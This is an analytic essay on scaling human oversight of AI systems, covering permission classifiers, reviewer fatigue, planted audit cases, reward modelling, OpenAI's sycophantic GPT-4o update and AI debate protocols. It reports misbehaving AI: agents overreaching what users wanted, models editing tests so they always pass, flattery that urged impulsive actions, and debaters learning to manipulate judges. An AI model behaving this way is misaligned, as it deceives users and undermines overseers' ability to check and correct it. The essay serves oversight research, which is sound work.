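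Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a quick filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was ambiguous.

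In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person who reads the prompt has an advantage here because they know what they meant. The August test gave people no chance to use that knowledge, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant. Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

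Few people seem to check every action carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Frequent prompts had apparently led many people to stop reviewing altogether, and a classifier that misses 17 per cent is a large improvement on no review.

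Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because people get less practice at the work and grow used to approving it. They want developers and employers to redesign the work around what people can attend to. They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever sounds confident, and a system trained on those approvals learns to sound confident. The company in the running example faces this risk because its evaluators learn from examples that the reviewers label.

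In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that users should not be held responsible for systems that were not designed to be overseen. A person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They describe an agent that had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. Its answer fell within the permitted tolerance by luck, and the researchers found the error only when they checked the steps.

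Checking every step is seldom practical. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages once takes half an hour. Passi and Singh prefer a few well-chosen cues. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one researcher could see at a glance from a simple plot of both whether the analysis still described a walking fly. The plot would not have revealed labels shifted by a single video frame.

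There is some evidence that better presentation helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a screen showing the consequences of an agent's action with a log containing the same evidence. People using the screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals. The monitor behind the screen sharply reduced unsafe effects when it was used as an automatic gate.

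Researchers have tried to help people find rare targets by slowing them down, splitting the display in two, and using eye tracking to show them where they had not yet looked, but none of these methods reliably solved the problem. Mitchell and colleagues make some similar proposals, such as adding deliberate friction before an approval. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They reject the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to read while an agent asks for authority to act. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not show that their proposals would work.

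The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and Anthropic wants people to look at high-stakes changes. They have not settled whether people who no longer approve routine actions will stay good at judging the important ones, and neither has measured this over months of work.

On present evidence, a company should let a classifier handle plainly dangerous commands, where people did badly, and have people judge what someone intended or whether the criteria are right. The remaining problem is making sure the 300 cases people review each day get proper scrutiny.

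### Fewer and larger decisions

People rejected 3 per cent of prompts but 39 per cent of plans, which is the best available reason to ask them about larger units of work. The comparison is imperfect because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Reviewing a larger unit can also reveal problems that separate approvals hide. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step might look harmless on its own.

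The company should show a reviewer the customer's request, the evaluator's verdict and the resulting payment together, and state clearly what will happen if they approve. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on information they had no time to read. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their effort for actions that can't.

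A reviewer who approves a plan should also compare it with the result, at least in high-stakes cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

Reviewers should also record their own verdict before they see the evaluator's, since people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen. This matters most for the random audit, because the company uses those human verdicts to correct the evaluator's scores. A reviewer who copies the evaluator's verdict makes the evaluator look more accurate than it is. Hiding the verdict takes some time, but the audit has little value without it.

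### Planted cases with known answers

Many countries require airports to test screeners' attention during real work with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below the standard must take remedial training.

Planted cases may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays helped students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. In an experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent when both kinds were planted, one more often than the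 other.

The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When 67 students searched for both T and O but saw only one of them planted, they got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted cases led people to look first at items resembling the planted target, not to search more of the display. A company that plants only wrong refund amounts will probably make its reviewers better at finding those, but not other errors.

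*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) gives a reason for caution about planting targets. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested an alternative in which one person read each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Volunteers searched for letters and then for shapes resembling tumours. In the second, more realistic test, they found more targets under the alternative but also raised more false alarms, and they distinguished images with targets from those without about as well as with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

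These results may differ because Becker and colleagues compared planting with no planting, while Chen and Howe compared it with a second reader at the same total workload. Adding planted cases may therefore be worthwhile, but not if it means giving up a second reader. The false alarms may also matter less to a company than to a hospital. A false alarm in a refund queue takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed error might cost $1,000.

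If three of each reviewer's 30 daily cases are planted, the company uses a tenth of its review capacity. In 20 working days, each reviewer sees 60 planted cases and the team sees 600. If the team catches 75 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. For a single reviewer with the same catch rate, the margin is about 11 points, so one bad month is weak grounds for action.

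The planted cases should resemble errors that complaints, audits and the second evaluator have uncovered, with new kinds added regularly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying real cases. Someone first judges them with ample time, then the company returns them to the normal queue to see how many errors reviewers miss under the usual load. Reviewers should learn how they did on the planted cases but not receive constant reassurance about all the others, since such reassurance made searchers more reluctant to report a target. The company must keep planted cases out of its error estimates and make sure that approving one never triggers a real payment.

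### Daily caps and warning signs

A cap on daily reviews works only if the operator responds when reviewers reach it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and each level of risk. When the work exceeds that load, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. If an incident tripled the queue in the running example, reviewers without a cap would have about three minutes a case. With a cap of 30 cases each, the company would have to hold the payments they couldn't check.

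A company should set the cap using its own tests at different caseloads, because neither Anthropic's 50 prompts nor Turan's assumed capacities describe its work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Between caseload tests, the company can monitor several signs that review is becoming automatic, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| What to record | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation |
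|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises through the day or when the queue is long | Easier cases arrive later |
| Reading time | Falls while approvals stay the same, or does not rise with longer cases | The reviewer has learned this type of case |
| Disagreement with the evaluator | Declines from month to month | The evaluator has improved |
| Requests for more evidence | Stop even when the stakes are high | The screen now shows more |
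| Planted errors caught | Declines | The planted cases have become harder |

An approval rate means little unless the company knows roughly how many errors to expect. A rate of 97 per cent could be normal for the 50 random cases but would be alarming for the 250 highest-ranked ones, because a careful reviewer would approve only about 64 per cent of those.

Nobody can read a 3,200-word record in 40 seconds, so a company that finds many approvals made that quickly does not need a statistical test to tell that reviewers are not reading the records in full. A long reading time proves less, because a reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave a case open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may turn it into a measure of performance. It is safer to respond to a bad result by giving the reviewer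 a break, a different task or a smaller queue.

Reviewers also need to keep the skills their reviews require. The World Economic Forum article compares them to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and proposes that people whose work depends on AI regularly practice without it. For the ten reviewers, that could mean deciding a few claims a week from the original documents, without an evaluator. This takes time from the 300 reviews, but it shows whether the reviewers could still do the work themselves.

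A reviewer who notices an error must be able to stop it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo the work. Otherwise, a payment could go out while a reviewer's objection waits for a manager, just as it would have under automatic approval.

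## Making one human judgment govern many machine judgments

The ten reviewers, giving every case their full attention, settle only 300 cases a day out of a million. To affect the other 999,700, their verdicts have to change how the evaluators judge. The reviewers can train an evaluator on their verdicts, write rules that every copy of it follows, or settle one disputed step in an argument between two AIs. They can also spend part of the day managing the evaluators instead of reviewing cases.

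### Training an evaluator on human verdicts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on that model's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot's backflip.

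In the running example, labelling 1 per cent of a day's judgments would take the ten reviewers 33 days and produce 10,000 labels. Once trained, the evaluator could make 250 million judgments in a working year, or 25,000 for each label.

Human verdicts are now only one of the signals companies use to train models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. The model then writes its own responses, which several reward signals score for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published principles and popularity with users. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preferences that people supplied in 2017. In recursive reward modelling, people still judge, with help from AI. Where a program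 can check the answer, as with tests for code, training may need no human verdict on individual answers.

Each of these saves attention but can teach the wrong thing. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems often cheat when a programming exercise is slightly misconfigured, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. Some systems that learned to do this then behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to code. Human feedback is also biased, since people may prefer answers that agree with them.

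A learned evaluator can be accurate on average but still be a poor target for training. Suppose it wrongly gives top marks to one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in 10,000 of the service's answers. A random sample of 300 would miss it 97 per cent of the time. But training rewards an agent for high scores, which pushes it towards answers the evaluator overrates. If the agent tries 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad kind. With 10,000 tries, the chance is 63 per cent. The company therefore needs people to judge a fresh sample of the agent's latest answers each time it trains against the evaluator.

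People might also teach a model how they reach a verdict, which would carry over to cases unlike the ones they labelled. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people who had questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about hard problems in law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 one dialogue from each person and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions, of which it could answer 75 per cent unaided. No dialogue raised its accuracy by the ten points needed to earn a bonus. The highest accuracy was 84.9 per cent, which could easily be luck, since it was the best of 192 results.

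### Writing rules that every evaluator follows

A sentence added to the criteria can change every later verdict it applies to, whereas a review corrects only one case. For example, specifying which criterion takes priority could settle most of the 83,000 judgments a day in which the scores might not determine the verdict.

AI companies use written principles the same way, on a much larger scale. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. That October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Both companies have moved towards giving reasons. Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment in cases its instructions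 don't cover.

Giving evaluators the reasons for a shared rule matters because a mistake in the rule reaches all of them as soon as the rule does. If a firm's head office sends a bad rule to a hundred branch managers, some of them will probably notice odd results and make exceptions or complain, but copies of one evaluator all read the rule the same way. An evaluator that knows the rule's purpose has at least some basis for flagging cases where the two conflict, but the company has to give it a way to do so.

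Suppose someone writes a rule that customers can claim a refund within 30 days of purchase, when the policy is 30 days from delivery, and this causes wrong refusals in 2 per cent of all judgments, or 20,000 a day. Fifty random reviews a day have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of these refusals on the first day and a 98 per cent chance by the fourth. However, reviewers who work from the same written criteria will agree with the evaluators, and the audit will report no errors. Reviewers should therefore check both whether each audited verdict follows the rule and whether it is right.

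It takes less work to catch the mistake before the rule goes into effect. The company can run the old and new criteria on the same day's cases and have reviewers read some of the cases where the verdict changes. Reading fifty of these cases would probably expose the refund mistake within hours, because nearly all of them would be refusals of valid claims.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

A correct rule can also fail because training does not reward following it. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April.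 On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The fault lay in the reward signals, which included a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

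Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes every conversation a little towards flattery, even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

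Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but their concerns were about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against the good results from the tests and the trial, launched the update, and said a week later that this had been "the wrong call".

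The measurements were weaker evidence than they looked because the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether it pleases them. The testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than the number of testers suggested.

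OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the trial results are good. It also planned tests for sycophancy, an optional early release for volunteers, and more weight for hands-on testing. But blocking every launch that makes a tester uneasy would also stop some good updates. Testers could instead pick out the replies that bothered them, and the ten reviewers could spend a day reading 300 replies from the new version, looking for the same problem. If 5 per cent of replies were too flattering, the reviewers would find about 15, and that count is easier to weigh against a trial result than a tester's unease.

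### How a debate reduces a large claim to one case

Rules and labels both depend on somebody being able to recognise a good answer. Some claims are too big for a person to check directly, such as an AI's claim that the evaluators made exactly 100 serious errors today. Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue about such a claim while a person judges.

Suppose Alice makes the claim about the 100 errors. She divides the million judgments into ten batches and gives the number of errors in each. If her total is wrong, at least one batch's count must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice divides that batch into ten, and Bob again names a count he thinks is wrong. After six rounds they disagree about one judgment, and a reviewer reads that case. The reviewer has checked that six sets of ten numbers add up and judged one case out of a million. Irving and colleagues give a similar example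 with prime numbers, where the last step is to check whether a single number is prime.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate never covers beaches or the weather, and the person judges only the point on which it ends. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

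The approach depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper says this claim has to be tested in each setting. In the counting example, Bob can win only if he knows which batch is wrong, so he needs to know how a reviewer would judge any of the million cases.

### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues compared debate with classes of problems in the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose answers are quick to verify once supplied, like a completed sudoku. If the same judge instead watches a debate in which both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, and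 the proof assumes that the judge is a fixed algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation of a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate the disputed step and three to check it. These debaters also have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error if there is one.

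A real Bob may not be able to find the false part of Alice's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater can easily produce a false argument that an equally capable opponent can't efficiently refute. Alice breaks a false claim into so many plausible parts that neither debater knows which is false. Bob can be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge an error. If one end point in a million is false and he chooses blindly at each of the six levels, his chance of reaching it is one in a million.

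Doubly-efficient debate, published in 2023, avoids this for some problems. It is called doubly efficient because it limits the computation required of both the debaters and the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one debater, Alice, reports a computation step by step. The other, Bob, can stop her at any step and ask for a ruling, which draws on human judgment. An honest Alice must be able to carry out the whole computation, so the method cannot handle claims whose supporting argument is too large for any debater to work through.

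Prover-estimator debate (2025) extends the guarantee to some of those larger claims, provided that they can be divided so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. Li and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the method. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, but not for each one. Bob can always beat a dishonest Alice, but how he does so may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which makes the debaters harder to train.

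Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same problems and gives a guarantee for every question. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one when he checks a random paper from her two-thirds. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

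This rule makes lies easier to find, but the debate now has to run many times because Bob's chance of finding a lie at every level is the product of his chances at each level. The table shows how many runs give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false claim if Bob chooses at random and each claim has about ten parts.

| What the claim needs | Chance of picking a lie at each level | Runs with two levels (100 end points) | Runs with six levels (a million end points) |
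|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of parts true, and Alice says all are | 1 in 2 | 11 | 191 |
| A majority of parts true, and Alice says two-thirds are | 1 in 4 | 47 | 12,270 |
| Every part true | 1 in 10 | 299 | 3 million |

If a person judged the end of every run, 191 runs would take the ten reviewers less than a day and 12,270 would take 41 days. Three million would take longer than reading all the end points, because Bob would visit some of them repeatedly if he picked at random. So it is enough for a person to read one path out of a million only when Bob knows where the lie is. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only to get verdicts.

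Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging, a problem the theory avoids by assuming that the judge makes none. If reviewers wrongly side against an honest Alice 1 per cent of the time, she has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. A company would need several reviewers to confirm any loss before rejecting her claim. It would also need a learned evaluator to judge most of the runs, with people checking a sample of its rulings. Irving and colleagues suggested using such an evaluator in 2018 because human time is expensive.

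### Experiments with human judges

The judge in Irving and colleagues' first experiment was a simple image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels.

Experiments with people have given less consistent results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had human debaters argue about a text that the judge could see only through verified quotations. Judges lost points for each further round, so that they would end the debate when more argument was no longer worth their time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises this and later studies as finding that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. It also reports that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, a weak AI judge did not do significantly better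 with a debate than by answering the question directly.

Recchia and colleagues tested a very simple relative of debate, in which people read an argument for each of two answers before questioning a model. They chose questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three out of four, and told participants that it was correct most of the time. People spent about seven minutes on each question, close to the ten minutes in the running example. Their accuracy was 71 per cent, lower than the 75 per cent they would have reached by always accepting the model's first answer.

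Seeing both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 69 per cent without. It did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight is needed. But people who saw both arguments were worse at estimating their own chance of being right. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

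Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. Much of the advantage seems to have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know. Any test of an oversight method should therefore compare it with simply accepting the evaluator's verdict.

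The largest recent study is more favourable to debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three turns of at most 100 words each.

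| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from a single debate is statistically significant but small. The percentages imply 92 people, of whom a net 15 moved to the correct answer. Their final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Voting did better than individual judges, but discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made only 28 per cent of the judgments. A company could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to another reviewer.

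Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. When no belief had been planted beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of one model discussed a case after the debate, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than copies in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. This is a problem for the plan to have learned evaluators judge most debates, and it makes human checks of their rulings more important.

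Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges, and notes that even trained judges are prone to errors such as anchoring on the first figure they hear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training by debate improved a model's mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to manipulate the AI judge. Another found that training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary RLAIF. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that the case for training honest systems through debate depends on a trustworthy reward signal and on other assumptions, including that obfuscated arguments don't defeat the debate.

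### Managing the evaluators

People can also work on the system that produces the verdicts, by writing instructions, building monitors and deciding which requests deserve an answer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call this "meta-work" in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and report that employees there are doing more of it. Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Neely (2026), relaying another writer's account of the report, writes in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that the rise took six months.

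The figure is a share of sessions, not of working time. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that an automatic classifier read a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and counted sessions spent on writing skills for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and documenting ways of working. A rise from 10 to 22 per cent would be too large to be chance even if the sample were spread over a full year, at about 170 chats a month. Classifier errors are harder to rule out because Anthropic has not released the underlying data.

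The shift happened because there was too much to read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) goes through the report's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

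Engineers could not read everything even if they worked all 168 hours of the week. They have built agents that sort requests from other agents, and they give agents performance reviews. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial and serious help with equal urgency, like a child whose "I need my juice box opened" sounds the same as a cut finger. If agents could rank their own requests by urgency, people would have less sorting to do.

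The report also found that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Neely cautions that measuring agents' idle time by the clock counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. Waiting is also harmless if the work is not urgent, and Hochstein points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

If the ten reviewers spent 22 per cent of their time managing evaluators, they would do 66 fewer reviews a day. At the error rate in the ranked queue, those reviews would have found about 24 serious errors. A day of this work is still worthwhile if it leads to a fix that prevents five errors a day, because the fix makes up for the loss within five days and keeps working. The company should record which fixes came from management time and how many errors each prevented, or it won't know whether the work was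 worth giving up 66 reviews a day.

Managing agents can also create more management work, so Simon's rule about saving attention applies to any agent that summarises other agents' requests. Anthropic's figures show that its staff do more of this work, but not whether each hour of it now covers more agents. Some indirect evidence suggests that quality has held up. When Anthropic compared code from the same person, month and part of the codebase, agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than handwritten code, though this counts only the faults that somebody noticed.

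### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

| Method | Where it suits | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training an evaluator | People recognise good work but can't define it | The evaluator's scores rise and human scores on a random sample don't |
| Writing a rule | Reviewers agree on the answer and can say why | The same mistake turns up several times in a small random sample |
| Holding a debate | The claim is large, and a person can judge its parts | The false side often wins debates with known answers |
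| Managing evaluators | The same fault keeps coming back | Management time grows and the error rate stays the same |

Debates with known answers work like the planted cases in the review queue. Running each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed, also shows whether judges favour the last speaker, a bias Carro and colleagues cite from earlier work. Debate is probably too slow for the million routine judgments. It is better suited to the few large claims the company relies on, such as the conclusion in a summary that no topic got worse this week.

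Suppose reviewers keep overturning refusals of insurance claims that arrive without a particular form. If they can explain that the form is optional for small claims, the company should add that to the criteria. If they agree on which refusals are wrong but can't say what those cases have in common, a few hundred of their verdicts could train the evaluator. If half the reviewers would pay the claims and half would refuse, someone with the authority to set the policy has to decide before the company uses either method, because otherwise it would apply one group's opinion to every such claim.
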